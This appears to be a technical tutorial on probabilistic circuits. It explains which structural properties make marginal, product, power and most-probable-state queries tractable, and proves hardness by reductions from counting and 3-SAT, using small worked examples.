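# Which audit questions remain intractable on tractable probabilistic circuits

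## Probabilistic circuits and the questions they answer quickly

A probabilistic circuit models a probability distribution over several variables as a graph of sums and products. The nodes at the bottom hold simple distributions, usually over one variable each. Above them, product nodes multiply their inputs and sum nodes take weighted averages. The user enters a state, which assigns a value to every variable, at the bottom, and the top node gives its probability. In a lender's records, for instance, a state specifies an applicant's age band, income band and district, and whether that applicant repaid.

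Most useful questions about such a distribution leave some variables unspecified. For example, a lender might ask how likely an applicant is to live in a given district and default, whatever their age and income. The answer is a marginal probability, the sum of the probabilities of every state that fits the description. Each unspecified yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states to add up, so a hundred such variables produce about 10^30 states. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Circuits* that this sum is hard to compute in general for Bayesian networks, which describe a distribution by a graph of direct dependences, and for neural generative models such as variational autoencoders and normalizing flows. A circuit with the right structure computes the sum exactly, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

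A query is a precisely stated computation of this kind. Choi and colleagues call a model tractable for a class of queries if it answers them exactly, in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Tractability therefore depends on the query as well as the model. An auditor cannot assume that a circuit described as tractable will answer a given question quickly, because the same circuit may compute a marginal quickly but have no known fast method for finding its most probable state.

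### From compiled networks to a common framework

The idea began as a way to speed up Bayesian networks. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013, usually cited in its 2003 journal version) starts from an ordinary probability table. For example, two variables A and B might have four joint states with probabilities 0.03, 0.27, 0.56 and 0.14, with A true in the first two. The method multiplies each entry by an indicator for its value of A and another for its value of B, then adds the rows to form a polynomial. Setting the indicator for "A false" to 0 and the other three to 1 gives the probability that A is true, which is 0.30.

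The polynomial has one term per state when written out in full, which saves no computation. Factoring it reduces the work because shared sub-expressions are computed only once. For a network of n variables, Darwiche gave a factored form that takes time n·exp(w) to build, where w measures how interconnected the network is. These factored polynomials became known as arithmetic circuits. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) presented a method for learning them from data, using a score that rewarded fit and penalised circuit size so that the search kept inference fast.

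Poon and Domingos (2012) dropped the compilation step in *Sum-Product Networks* (first presented in 2011). They proposed learning a model directly in a form that can be computed efficiently, and reported that it completed missing parts of images better than the deep networks of the time. Several closely related models appeared under other names over the following years. Choi and colleagues gathered them into one framework in 2020 and named it probabilistic circuits, in a manuscript they label an incomplete work in progress. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes circuits as a shared language for existing models rather than a new model class.

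Recent work uses probabilistic circuits in quite different ways. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses them to predict several bytes at a time. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) turns ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and their relations, into circuits that bring logical knowledge into classification. *SymCircuit* (2026) learns the circuit's graph by reinforcement learning. Speed on modern hardware was long an obstacle. Peharz recalls that an early implementation ran about 50 times slower than a comparable neural network, and that a later design was only about five times slower, even with standard library routines.

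### Nodes, and a circuit small enough to check by hand

*Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) defines a probabilistic circuit as a rooted graph without cycles, containing three kinds of node. An input node returns the value of a simple distribution over one variable. A product node returns the product of its children's values. A sum node with children p₁, …, pₖ returns θ₁p₁(x) + … + θₖpₖ(x), where the weights θ are non-negative and add up to 1. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't reduce the range of distributions that the circuits relevant here can represent, because Peharz and co-workers showed how to normalise other non-negative weights without changing the graph or the distribution.

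The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on. For a sum or product node, this is the union of its children's scopes. The support of a node is the set of states for which its value is nonzero. The size of a circuit is the number of edges in its graph, which roughly measures how much arithmetic one evaluation takes.

One example is a circuit over two binary variables, X1 and X2. Its root is a sum node over three components, A, B and C, with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each component is a product of one input node for X1 and one for X2. Component A always produces the state (0,0). In B, X1 is always 1, and X2 is 1 with probability 0.9. In C, X2 is always 1, and X1 is 1 with probability 0.9. The graph has nine edges, three from the root to the products and six from the products to the inputs. Evaluating the circuit on each of the four states gives the whole joint distribution.

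| State (X1, X2) | 0.4 × A | 0.3 × B | 0.3 × C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

A sum node can also be read as a hidden choice. One picks A, B or C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then draws X1 and X2 independently from the chosen component. X1 and X2 are independent only within a component. In the circuit as a whole, each equals 1 with probability 0.57. If they were independent there too, both would equal 1 with probability 0.57², or about 0.32, but the probability in the table is 0.54.

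This circuit is shallow, with a single sum node. Larger circuits stack sums and products in many layers and reuse the same node in several places. Multiplying out any of them gives a flat mixture like the one above, possibly with exponentially many components, but the graph stays small because those components share nodes.

### Structural properties

Making marginals easy to compute requires restrictions on the graph beyond the definition so far. Each restriction concerns either the scopes or the supports of the nodes.

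A sum node is smooth if all its children have the same scope. Let the input node [X1=1] return 1 when X1 equals 1 and 0 otherwise, and define [X2=1] similarly. The sum 0.5·[X1=1] + 0.5·[X2=1] is not smooth, because its children depend on different variables. The root of the three-component circuit is smooth, because A, B and C all depend on both variables.

Decomposability, the corresponding condition on product nodes, requires a node's children to depend on disjoint sets of variables. The product [X1=1]·[X2=1] satisfies it, but [X1=1]·[X1=0] does not. A circuit is smooth if all its sum nodes are smooth, and decomposable if all its product nodes are decomposable. Over discrete variables, a simple procedure can make any decomposable circuit smooth with at most a quadratic increase in size, but in general no procedure can make circuits decomposable with so small an increase.

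A sum node is deterministic if its children have disjoint supports, so that at most one of them is nonzero for any complete state. A sum over A and B alone would be deterministic, because A is nonzero only when X1=0 and B only when X1=1. With C added, the root is not deterministic, because B and C both return 0.9 on the state (1,1). This overlap doesn't affect the computation of marginals, but it matters for finding the most probable state, because determinism allows the maximization to be moved from a sum node to its children.

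The remaining two properties constrain how product nodes divide their variables. A vtree is a binary tree whose leaves are the variables, and each branching splits the variables below it into two sets. A circuit is structured-decomposable if all its product nodes split their variables according to the same vtree. If one product over X1, X2 and X3 separates {X1, X2} from {X3} and another separates {X1} from {X2, X3}, the circuit may still be decomposable, but no single vtree contains both splits. The three-component circuit is structured-decomposable because its two variables can be split in only one way.

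Compatibility extends the same idea to queries that combine two circuits. Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, call two smooth and decomposable circuits compatible if their product nodes can be rearranged so that products with the same scope split it in the same way. Two circuits that both separate {X1, X2} from {X3}, and then X1 from X2, are compatible. If the second instead separates {X1} from {X2, X3}, and neither pair factorises further, the two are not compatible. Allowing rearrangement matters because a product of three single-variable factors can be bracketed in any order, so mixtures of fully factorised distributions, such as the three-component circuit, are compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables. Peharz uses the word more narrowly, for structured-decomposable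 circuits with identical structure and different parameters. The wider definition is the useful one for an auditor, who will seldom have two circuits with the same graph.

### Why a marginal takes one pass

Suppose an auditor wants the probability of some observed values y, with the remaining variables Z summed out. At a smooth sum node the order of summation does not matter:

Σ_z Σ_i θᵢpᵢ(y,z) = Σ_i θᵢ Σ_z pᵢ(y,z).

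So the marginal of a mixture is the mixture of its components' marginals. At a decomposable product node with two children, each variable in Z belongs to one child only, and the sum breaks into two factors:

Σ_z p₁(y₁,z₁)·p₂(y₂,z₂) = (Σ_z₁ p₁(y₁,z₁)) · (Σ_z₂ p₂(y₂,z₂)).

Applying these two steps from the root downwards moves the summation past every sum and product to the input nodes, where it is trivial because a normalised distribution over a single variable sums to 1. In practice, an implementation works upwards. It sets each input node on a summed-out variable to 1, evaluates the other input nodes at their observed values, and runs the circuit as usual. It processes each edge once, so the time is linear in the size of the circuit. For continuous variables, integrals replace sums, and the same argument holds if the input distributions are easy to integrate.

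To compute the probability that X1=1 in the three-component circuit, we set all the X2 inputs to 1. Component A then returns 0·1 = 0, B returns 1·1 = 1, and C returns 0.9·1 = 0.9. The root gives 0.4·0 + 0.3·1 + 0.3·0.9 = 0.57, which agrees with the table's 0.54 + 0.03.

The two faulty examples above show what goes wrong otherwise. Over the four states, 0.5·[X1=1] + 0.5·[X2=1] takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2, but the upward pass returns 1 because each child is missing a factor of 2 for the variable it does not mention. The product [X1=1]·[X1=0] is 0 in every state, but the pass again returns 1 because it sums out X1 twice, independently. Choi and colleagues prove that the pass gives correct marginals for every choice of parameters only if the graph is smooth and decomposable. With particular parameters, the pass can be correct even when the graph is neither. Poon and Domingos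 exhibit a small network that violates both conditions and still gives correct answers because its two errors cancel. The theorem also does not rule out some other fast algorithm for a particular graph.

A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, so computing it takes two passes. The probability that X2=1 given X1=1, for example, is 0.54/0.57, or about 0.947. Peharz describes an alternative that builds a new circuit for the conditional distribution. It keeps the same graph, multiplies each weight by the probability that its component gives to the evidence, and then rescales the weights. Given X1=1, component A's weight drops to 0, B's rises to 0.3/0.57 ≈ 0.526 and C's to 0.27/0.57 ≈ 0.474. The auditor can then compute any further marginal of this circuit in a single pass.

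Two extensions need little extra computation. Darwiche showed that differentiating the polynomial with respect to its indicators gives the marginals of all single variables at once, so one upward and one downward pass replace a separate run for each variable. The same two kinds of node can also propagate means and covariances, using vectors or matrices instead of single numbers. They cannot propagate a maximum this way, so *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) requires determinism as well as smoothness and decomposability before treating the most probable state as tractable.

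### What it means for a query to be hard

Claims that a query is intractable nearly always rest on one of three labels from complexity theory: NP-hard, coNP-hard or #P-hard. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The assignment itself is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as establishing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Establishing that no state violates a rule is a similar task, since one counterexample refutes the claim but a proof may have to cover every case. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.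 Counting is the most demanding of the three tasks because the count also shows whether any satisfying assignment exists.

Researchers establish such labels by reduction. They take a problem already known to be hard and show how to quickly translate any instance of it into an instance of the new problem whose answer also gives the answer to the original. Translating in the other direction, from the new problem to the hard one, would not show that the new problem is hard.

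Choi and colleagues give a reduction that fits on a few lines and explains why circuits need decomposability. It starts from formulas such as (X1 or X2) and (X2 or X3), with two variables per clause and no negations. The task is to count the ways of choosing a satisfying assignment together with one true variable from each clause, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979. Now introduce a selector variable for each clause, Y1 and Y2, and build the circuit

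([Y1=1]·[X1=1] + [Y1=0]·[X2=1]) · ([Y2=1]·[X2=1] + [Y2=0]·[X3=1]).

It returns 1 exactly when the selectors pick a true variable in both clauses, so its total over all states is the count, which here is 10. The upward pass returns 4 instead, because X2 occurs in both factors, which makes the top product non-decomposable, and neither sum is smooth. A fast exact method for summing out variables in every circuit of this form would count the solutions of every such formula, so summing out variables is #P-hard in circuits without decomposability.

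The example also shows how little we can infer about a single case from a hardness theorem. We can find the 10 by hand by checking the eight assignments to X1, X2 and X3. The theorem rules out an algorithm that answers the query exactly in polynomial time on every circuit in an infinite family, unless P = NP or a similarly unlikely equality holds. One circuit from the family may still be easy because it is small. For example, a computer can list all of the roughly 1.07 billion states of 30 binary variables. A circuit may also be easy because it has some regularity that the theorem's conditions leave out. Hard instances produced by a reduction can look quite unlike circuits learned from data. Whether the answer can be approximated efficiently is a separate question that a theorem about exact answers does not settle.

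If a query is hard for a family of circuits, the auditor loses the guarantee of a quick answer. Speed on one circuit doesn't guarantee speed on the next, and any general-purpose exact tool must be expected to run out of time on some of them. Even a positive result guarantees only that the time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, which may be enormous. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes this tradeoff between fast queries and circuit size for logical circuits, which have and-gates and or-gates where probabilistic ones have products and sums. Decomposability alone allows satisfiability to be decided in linear time, and adding determinism and smoothness allows satisfying assignments to be counted in linear time. But some functions with small decomposable circuits have only exponentially large ones when determinism is also required.

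Choi and colleagues conclude that some distributions have no smooth and decomposable circuit of polynomial size unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. A Bayesian network gives the probability of a complete state in time linear in the number of its variables, but computing its marginals is #P-complete. If every such network had an equivalent smooth and decomposable circuit of polynomial size, its marginals could be computed in time linear in the circuit's size once the circuit had been built.

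## Deciding whether an audit question is tractable on a given circuit

An auditor can often tell whether a question is tractable before computing anything. Vergari and colleagues treat a query as a pipeline of simple operations. Each operation takes one or two circuits and returns a new circuit, and a summation at the end turns the last circuit into a number. The auditor writes the question as a formula and breaks it into these operations. The auditor then works backwards from the summation to find which structural properties each operation needs, and checks that the circuit has them. If every check succeeds, running the operations in order answers the question exactly.

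### Writing the question as operations on circuits

Suppose a lender has one circuit, p, for last year's applicants and another, q, for this year's. If one applicant is drawn at random from each year, the probability that their records are identical is Σ_x p(x)q(x). Computing this requires multiplying the two circuits, then summing over all variables. Finding the most probable record this year requires a single maximization of q(x) over x.

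Arithmetic on single numbers, such as dividing two probabilities to get a conditional probability with fixed evidence, takes almost no computation and places no condition on the circuit. If the evidence varies inside a sum, as it does in the backdoor adjustment that estimates the effect of an intervention, the division has to hold for every value of the evidence at once, so it becomes a quotient of two circuits. The auditor should also simplify the formula before splitting it into operations. For example, the exponential of log p(x) contains two operations that are hard in general, but the expression simplifies to p(x).

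For most of these operations, Vergari and colleagues give a structural condition under which a fast algorithm exists and prove a hardness result for circuits that lack it. Their list omits the maximum, but *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) covers it. In the table, s and t are the sizes |p| and |q|, and times are up to a constant factor. For operations that return a circuit, hardness means that it is hard to produce the result as a smooth and decomposable circuit, the form required for the final summation.

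| Operation | Sufficient condition | Time | Properties of the result | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization, Σ_z p | smooth, decomposable | s | smooth, decomposable | #P-hard without decomposability |
| Maximum, max_x p | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | s | a number | NP-hard without determinism |
| Sum, θ₁p + θ₂q | decomposable | s + t | decomposable, but often not deterministic | NP-hard if the result must be deterministic |
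| Product, p·q | compatible | s·t | decomposable; deterministic if p and q are | #P-hard without compatibility |
| Whole-number power, pⁿ | structured-decomposable | sⁿ | structured-decomposable | #P-hard without structured decomposability |
| Real power, p^α | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | s | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | #P-hard without determinism |
| Quotient, p/q | compatible, with q deterministic | s·t | decomposable; deterministic if p is | #P-hard if q is not deterministic |
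| Logarithm, log p | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | s | smooth, decomposable | #P-hard without determinism |
| Exponential, exp p | p is a weighted sum of its variables | s | structured-decomposable | #P-hard in general |

Determinism helps when raising a circuit to a real power because at most one child of a deterministic sum node is nonzero for any given state. Where the node is nonzero, (θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂)^α therefore equals θ₁^α·p₁^α + θ₂^α·p₂^α, counting only the nonzero child's term. The power can then be applied to each weight and child separately, so the new circuit keeps the old graph with different weights and inputs.

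An operation can move down through a circuit in this way only if it turns sums or products into other sums or products. Vergari and colleagues show that the only continuous functions that do this are linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials. Counting the states with a probability above 1%, for instance, requires a threshold, which is none of these, so the procedure does not determine whether that question is tractable.

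### Keeping track of properties between operations

Wang and colleagues generalise the method with semirings. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey the distributive law. Ordinary arithmetic on probabilities is one example, and replacing addition with taking the larger value gives another. Summing variables out and maximising over them then become the same operation, which they call aggregation, so a single analysis covers questions that mix the two.

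Wang and colleagues also track which properties survive each step. This matters because a circuit can lose a property partway through a pipeline. The circuit [X1=1]·[X2=1] + [X1=1]·[X2=0] is deterministic because its two children require different values of X2. Summing out X2 leaves [X1=1] + [X1=1], which is not deterministic because the children overlap completely. The largest value over X1 is 2, but Wang and colleagues report that an algorithm published by Kiesel, Totis and Kimmig in 2022 returns 1, even though the circuit meets the algorithm's stated conditions.

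In such a case, the auditor needs Q-determinism, where Q is the set of variables that remain. Every sum node that involves a variable in Q must have at most one nonzero child once the values of Q are fixed. Aggregation preserves this property as long as it removes no variable in Q.

Multiplying two circuits can also make them incompatible with a third. Suppose the variables fall into four groups, G1 to G4, where p separates G1 from G2 and G3 together, and q separates G1 from G2 and G4 together. A circuit r that separates G3 from G4 is compatible with both p and q, because it shares only one group with each. But the product p·q keeps G3 and G4 on the same side of its split, so r is not compatible with it. An auditor who checks only the original circuits in pairs would miss this.

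Wang and colleagues also identify products that are faster to compute than the table indicates. If two circuits have matching graphs and divide the states among the children of their sum nodes in the same way, only matching children overlap, and multiplying the circuits takes linear time. The simplest case is multiplying a deterministic circuit by itself, and the circuit need not be structured-decomposable.

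### Working backwards from the final sum

Vergari and colleagues demonstrate the backward trace on Rényi's α-divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The main step in computing it is the sum Σ_x p(x)^α·q(x)^(1−α). The remaining steps, taking a logarithm and multiplying by a constant, operate only on the single number this sum produces.

With α = 1.5, the final summation requires the product of p^1.5 and q^−0.5 to be a smooth and decomposable circuit, so these two powers must be compatible. Taking a real power of a circuit requires the circuit to be deterministic and leaves its graph unchanged, so the powers are compatible whenever p and q are. The question is therefore tractable, in time proportional to |p||q|, if p and q are compatible and both deterministic.

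When α = 2, the factor p² is a whole-number power, so p has to be structured-decomposable instead of deterministic. Only q still has to be deterministic, but the time rises to |p|²|q|. Compatibility with q usually implies that p is structured-decomposable, except when q is a mixture of fully factorised distributions. In that case p can be any smooth and decomposable circuit, including one that no known method can square efficiently, so the auditor has to check separately that p is structured-decomposable.

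When a condition fails, the trace shows which operation is responsible and therefore where an approximation would have to go. A failed condition does not prove that the whole question is hard, because the conditions are sufficient for tractability but, as Wang and colleagues point out, may not be necessary for a particular query.

### Why multiplying two circuits is hard

Both the identical-records question and the divergence require multiplying two circuits. Vergari and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard when the circuits are not compatible, even if each is deterministic and structured-decomposable. Their proof converts a 3-SAT formula into two small circuits whose product counts the formula's satisfying assignments. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that each contain three variables or negated variables.

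A formula with two clauses is enough to show the construction:

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or not X2 or X3).

The first clause rules out only the assignment 000 and the second only 110, so six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

Now give each clause its own copy of every variable. The copies X1a, X2a and X3a belong to the first clause, and X1b, X2b and X3b to the second. These six copies have 64 joint states. The states that correspond to an assignment of the original variables are those in which both copies of each variable agree. A circuit β checks for agreement:

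β = E1·E2·E3, where Ei = [Xia=1]·[Xib=1] + [Xia=0]·[Xib=0].

It returns 1 on 2·2·2 = 8 states and 0 on the rest.

A circuit γ checks each clause on that clause's own copies of the variables, whether or not copies of the same variable agree across clauses. It is the product Ka·Kb, where Ka is a sum node with seven children, one for each setting of X1a, X2a and X3a that satisfies the first clause, such as [X1a=1]·[X2a=0]·[X3a=0]. Kb is built the same way for the second clause, so γ returns 1 on 7·7 = 49 states. In a longer formula, most clauses leave some variables unmentioned, and γ allows those clauses' copies of the unmentioned variables to take either value.

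Each circuit on its own is smooth and decomposable. Each is also deterministic, because the children of every sum node describe mutually exclusive settings, and structured-decomposable, because β splits the copies only by variable and γ splits them only by clause. For n variables and m clauses, their sizes grow only in proportion to nm. One upward pass through each circuit computes its total, which is 8 for β and 49 for γ.

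The product β·γ returns 1 exactly when the copies agree and every clause holds, so its total over the 64 states is the number of satisfying assignments, which is 6. The two easily computed totals, 8 and 49, don't determine it. If agreement and clause satisfaction were independent, the total would be 8·49/64 = 6.125. Any method that built β·γ as a decomposable circuit in polynomial time, for every formula, could then count the formula's satisfying assignments in one more pass. Since that counting problem is #P-hard, building the product as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard too.

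A direct attempt fails because β and γ split the copies differently. The factors of β cover {X1a, X1b}, {X2a, X2b} and {X3a, X3b}, while those of γ cover {X1a, X2a, X3a} and {X1b, X2b, X3b}. No factor of β covers the same variables as a factor of γ, so the factors can't be paired. Multiplying out β first would give eight terms here, and 2ⁿ terms for n variables.

### Why compatible circuits escape

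In compatible circuits the factors do pair up. Suppose a product node p₁p₂ in one circuit and a product node q₁q₂ in the other split their variables in the same way. Then

(p₁p₂)·(q₁q₂) = (p₁q₁)·(p₂q₂),

and the two smaller products on the right depend on separate variables, so the result is decomposable. Two sum nodes multiply by the distributive law, which pairs every child of one with every child of the other:

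(Σ_i θᵢpᵢ)·(Σ_j θ′ⱼqⱼ) = Σ_i Σ_j θᵢθ′ⱼ·(pᵢqⱼ).

The algorithm repeats these two steps down to the input nodes and stores every result for reuse. It handles each pair of nodes at most once, so its running time is at most proportional to |p||q|.

For example, multiplying the three-component circuit from the previous section by itself and summing gives the probability that two independent draws are identical. Its components A, B and C have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A paired with itself contributes 0.4² = 0.16. B paired with itself contributes 0.3²·(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.0738, and C paired with itself contributes the same. A never overlaps with B or C, so those pairs contribute 0. The pair B and C contributes 2·0.3·0.3·0.9·0.9 = 0.1458. The total is 0.4534, which matches the sum of the squared probabilities in the earlier table, 0.40² + 0.03² + 0.03² + 0.54².

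The bound |p||q| is usually pessimistic for deterministic circuits, because many pairs of nodes have disjoint supports and can be omitted from the product. Vergari and colleagues found that, for deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits learned from 20 public datasets, a product was only slightly larger than the larger of its two input circuits.

### Squares and higher powers

A single circuit can contain the same conflict. Add β and γ under one sum node to get a circuit that is smooth and decomposable but not structured-decomposable, because its two halves split the copies differently. Squaring it gives

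(β + γ)² = β² + γ² + 2βγ.

Both β and γ return only 0 or 1, so their squares still total 8 and 49. On the two-clause formula, the square of β + γ totals 69. Subtracting 8 and 49 and halving the rest gives 6, the number of satisfying assignments. A fast method for squaring every smooth and decomposable circuit could therefore be used to count the solutions of every 3-SAT formula, so squaring is #P-hard on such circuits. This means that computing how often two draws from the same model coincide is also hard in general, even though it involves no second model.

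Structured decomposability removes this obstacle, since the circuit is then compatible with itself. But computing an nth power by repeated multiplication takes time |p|ⁿ, and Vergari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be polynomial in both |p| and n unless P = NP. Their proof uses a circuit that returns the fraction of a formula's m clauses that an assignment satisfies. This fraction is 1 for a satisfying assignment and at most (m − 1)/m for any other. Raising it to a high enough power makes the values below 1 negligible in total, even when there are exponentially many of them, so the sum over all assignments shows whether a satisfying one exists. The required power grows only with the square of the number of variables or clauses, whichever is larger. An auditor can reasonably treat squares and cubes as tractable on a structured-decomposable circuit, but not powers that grow with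 the problem.

### Checking that the circuit has the properties

Smoothness, decomposability, structured decomposability and compatibility depend only on scopes, so a program can check them by listing the scope of every node in one upward pass and comparing the lists. *PeTeR* (2026), a paper on making trained circuits more robust, defines the last two properties entirely by scopes. Its definition of compatibility requires the splits to match as written, so a program that also regroups the factors of a product will recognise more compatible pairs.

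Determinism is harder to check because it depends on supports, and a support can contain exponentially many states. The sum node in the circuit β + γ is deterministic exactly when no state makes both β and γ nonzero, which means the formula has no satisfying assignment. For the two-clause formula, β and γ are both nonzero in six states, so the node is not deterministic. A formula with all eight possible clauses on X1, X2 and X3 has no satisfying assignment, so its node is deterministic. A fast test that worked on every circuit would therefore decide whether a given 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, so checking determinism is coNP-hard. Amarilli and Capelli (2024) report the same hardness for logical circuits in *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory*.

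Sampling can disprove determinism by finding a single state on which two children of a sum node are both nonzero, but finding no such state in a million samples does not prove determinism.

For structured-decomposable circuits over discrete variables, the product algorithm gives an exact test of determinism. The children of each sum node are compatible, so the auditor can multiply each pair and sum the product over all assignments. The total is zero exactly when the two supports are disjoint, and testing the whole circuit takes at most quadratic time. In the three-component circuit, A·B and A·C total 0 but B·C totals 0.81, so the root is not deterministic. The test does not help with β + γ, because its two halves are not compatible.

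For other circuits, the assurance has to come from the construction or from a certificate. Amarilli and Capelli describe decision gates, which branch on the value of one variable. The probabilistic equivalent is a sum node of the form θ₀·[X=0]·p₀ + θ₁·[X=1]·p₁. Its children can never both be nonzero, and a program can detect the pattern from the graph alone. Compilers that branch on one variable at a time produce logical circuits in which every or-gate is a decision gate.

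A certificate is extra information that makes a difficult check quick. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) attaches a clause to every dead end of a logical circuit built from decision gates, and proves that a program can then check the labelled circuit in polynomial time. The labels help show that the circuit represents the formula it came from, which determinism alone would not. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) applies certified compilation to counting satisfying assignments, and *count-catcher* (2026) turns counting certificates into theorems for the proof checker Lean. For a learned probabilistic circuit, a simple certificate of determinism could name, for each pair of children of a sum node, a variable to which they always give different values.

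An auditor should repeat these checks whenever someone modifies the circuit. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) warns that extra dependencies or operations can "silently break tractability" if they do not follow the circuit's factorisation.

### What fast marginals alone do not guarantee

Some models that are not circuits also have fast marginals, and an auditor might expect closely related sums to be fast on them too. One such sum gives the probability that an application raises exactly three of twenty warning flags. It adds up the probabilities of all states with a given number of ones, regardless of which variables are one.

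If a circuit over binary variables is smooth and decomposable, an auditor can easily compute the probability that exactly k variables equal 1. The auditor multiplies the value of every input node by t when its variable equals 1, then evaluates the circuit with polynomials in t instead of numbers. For the three-component circuit, the result is 0.40 + 0.06t + 0.54t². The coefficient of t is the probability that exactly one of the two variables equals 1, which matches the table's 0.03 + 0.03.

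Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* that fast marginals do not guarantee a fast answer in general. Their counterexample is a function of binary variables x₁, …, xₙ and two more, y_ijk and z_ijk, for every triple of indices. It returns 1 if, for every triple, y_ijk + x_i + x_j + x_k is odd and exactly one of y_ijk and z_ijk equals 1. Otherwise it returns 0.

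Its marginals are easy to compute. Fixing some of the variables leaves a system of linear equations modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds how many of the equations are independent. With N unfixed variables and r independent equations, a consistent system has 2^(N−r) solutions.

However, Gaussian elimination doesn't count the ones in each solution. Setting y_ijk to 0 forces x_i + x_j + x_k to be odd, while leaving y_ijk free doesn't constrain the x variables, so we can encode any system of such three-variable equations by choosing which y variables to set to 0. The y and z variables together always contribute exactly n³ ones. Counting the solutions with n³ + k ones is therefore the same as counting the solutions of the chosen system with exactly k ones among the x variables, which is #P-complete.

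Broadrick and colleagues show that sums of this kind are fast for a broad class of arithmetic circuits, which includes sum-product networks and the other main circuit models with tractable marginals. So no efficient procedure can build such circuits for their function unless counting satisfying assignments is easy. An auditor with only a fast marginal routine therefore cannot assume that the model has an equivalent small circuit, or that the other operations in the table are available.

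Virtual evidence rescales the probabilities of a variable's values by arbitrary factors, instead of ruling some values out. Computing marginals quickly under all such rescalings is harder than computing ordinary marginals quickly. Broadrick and colleagues prove that any function that allows it has small circuits, assuming a computer that can store and combine real numbers exactly. Whether the same holds for ordinary computers remains open.

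## Finding the most probable complete state

An auditor who wants a typical case, such as the most common profile among applicants who defaulted, needs the most probable complete state given some evidence. This is the MAP query. It takes linear time on a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit, but is NP-hard without determinism. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mei, Jiang and Tu, 2018) points out that most algorithms that learn circuits from data do not guarantee determinism. Auditors will therefore often face the NP-hard case.

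### Max-product

The standard method, max-product, replaces every sum in the circuit with a maximum. In an upward pass, each input node returns the highest value it can take given the evidence, each product node multiplies its children's values, and each sum node takes the largest weighted value among its children. A downward pass from the root then follows the child that gave each sum node its maximum and every child of each product node, until it reaches one input node per variable. The values that maximise those input nodes form the returned state.

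A maximum can always move past a decomposable product node, because the children share no variables and each can be maximised alone. Moving it past a sum node relies on determinism. If at most one of two children is nonzero for any state, their weighted sum equals the larger of the two terms, so

max_x (θ₁p₁(x) + θ₂p₂(x)) = max(θ₁·max_x p₁(x), θ₂·max_x p₂(x)).

*On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Gens and colleagues, 2016) proves that max-product is exact on deterministic circuits by applying these two steps from the input nodes up to the root.

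Without determinism, several children can contribute to the same state, and the left side can exceed the right, as it does in the three-component circuit. The best state of component A is (0,0), which scores 0.4·1 = 0.40. The best state of both B and C is (1,1), which scores 0.3·0.9 = 0.27 in each. Max-product therefore returns (0,0), which has probability 0.40. The most probable state is (1,1), with probability 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.54.

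Mei and colleagues describe the failure in terms of parse trees. A parse tree keeps one child of every sum node it reaches and all children of every product node. Its value for a state is the product of the weights and input values it contains, and a state's probability is the sum of the values of all its trees. Max-product finds the tree with the highest value. In a deterministic circuit, each state has at most one tree with a nonzero value, so the tree with the highest value also gives the most probable state.

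### The early claim that max-product is exact

Poon and Domingos stated that max-product finds the most probable state of any decomposable network. Their formula maximised over the observed variables together with the hidden choice at each sum node. In the example, the most probable combination is component A with the state (0,0), at 0.40. But an auditor asking about applicants needs the probabilities summed over the hidden choices, because it doesn't matter which component produced an applicant. Applications of the algorithm discarded the hidden choices and kept the observed values, which only approximates the most probable observed state.

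Peharz and colleagues showed that the claim was incomplete even for the combined question. When one branch is selected at the root, the sum nodes in the other branches have no effect, and the original model did not then define a distribution for their hidden variables. They supplied the missing distributions by adding nodes to the circuit. Fixing every hidden variable in the augmented circuit leaves at most one nonzero child at each sum node. The augmented circuit is therefore deterministic, and max-product finds its most probable combination of observed and hidden values.

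Running max-product on the original circuit amounts to assuming that each unused hidden variable takes one particular value with certainty. This biases the result towards branches with few sum nodes. For example, ten two-way choices with equal weights multiply a tree's value by 1/1,024, even if every option supports the same state. A branch without sum nodes has no such reduction.

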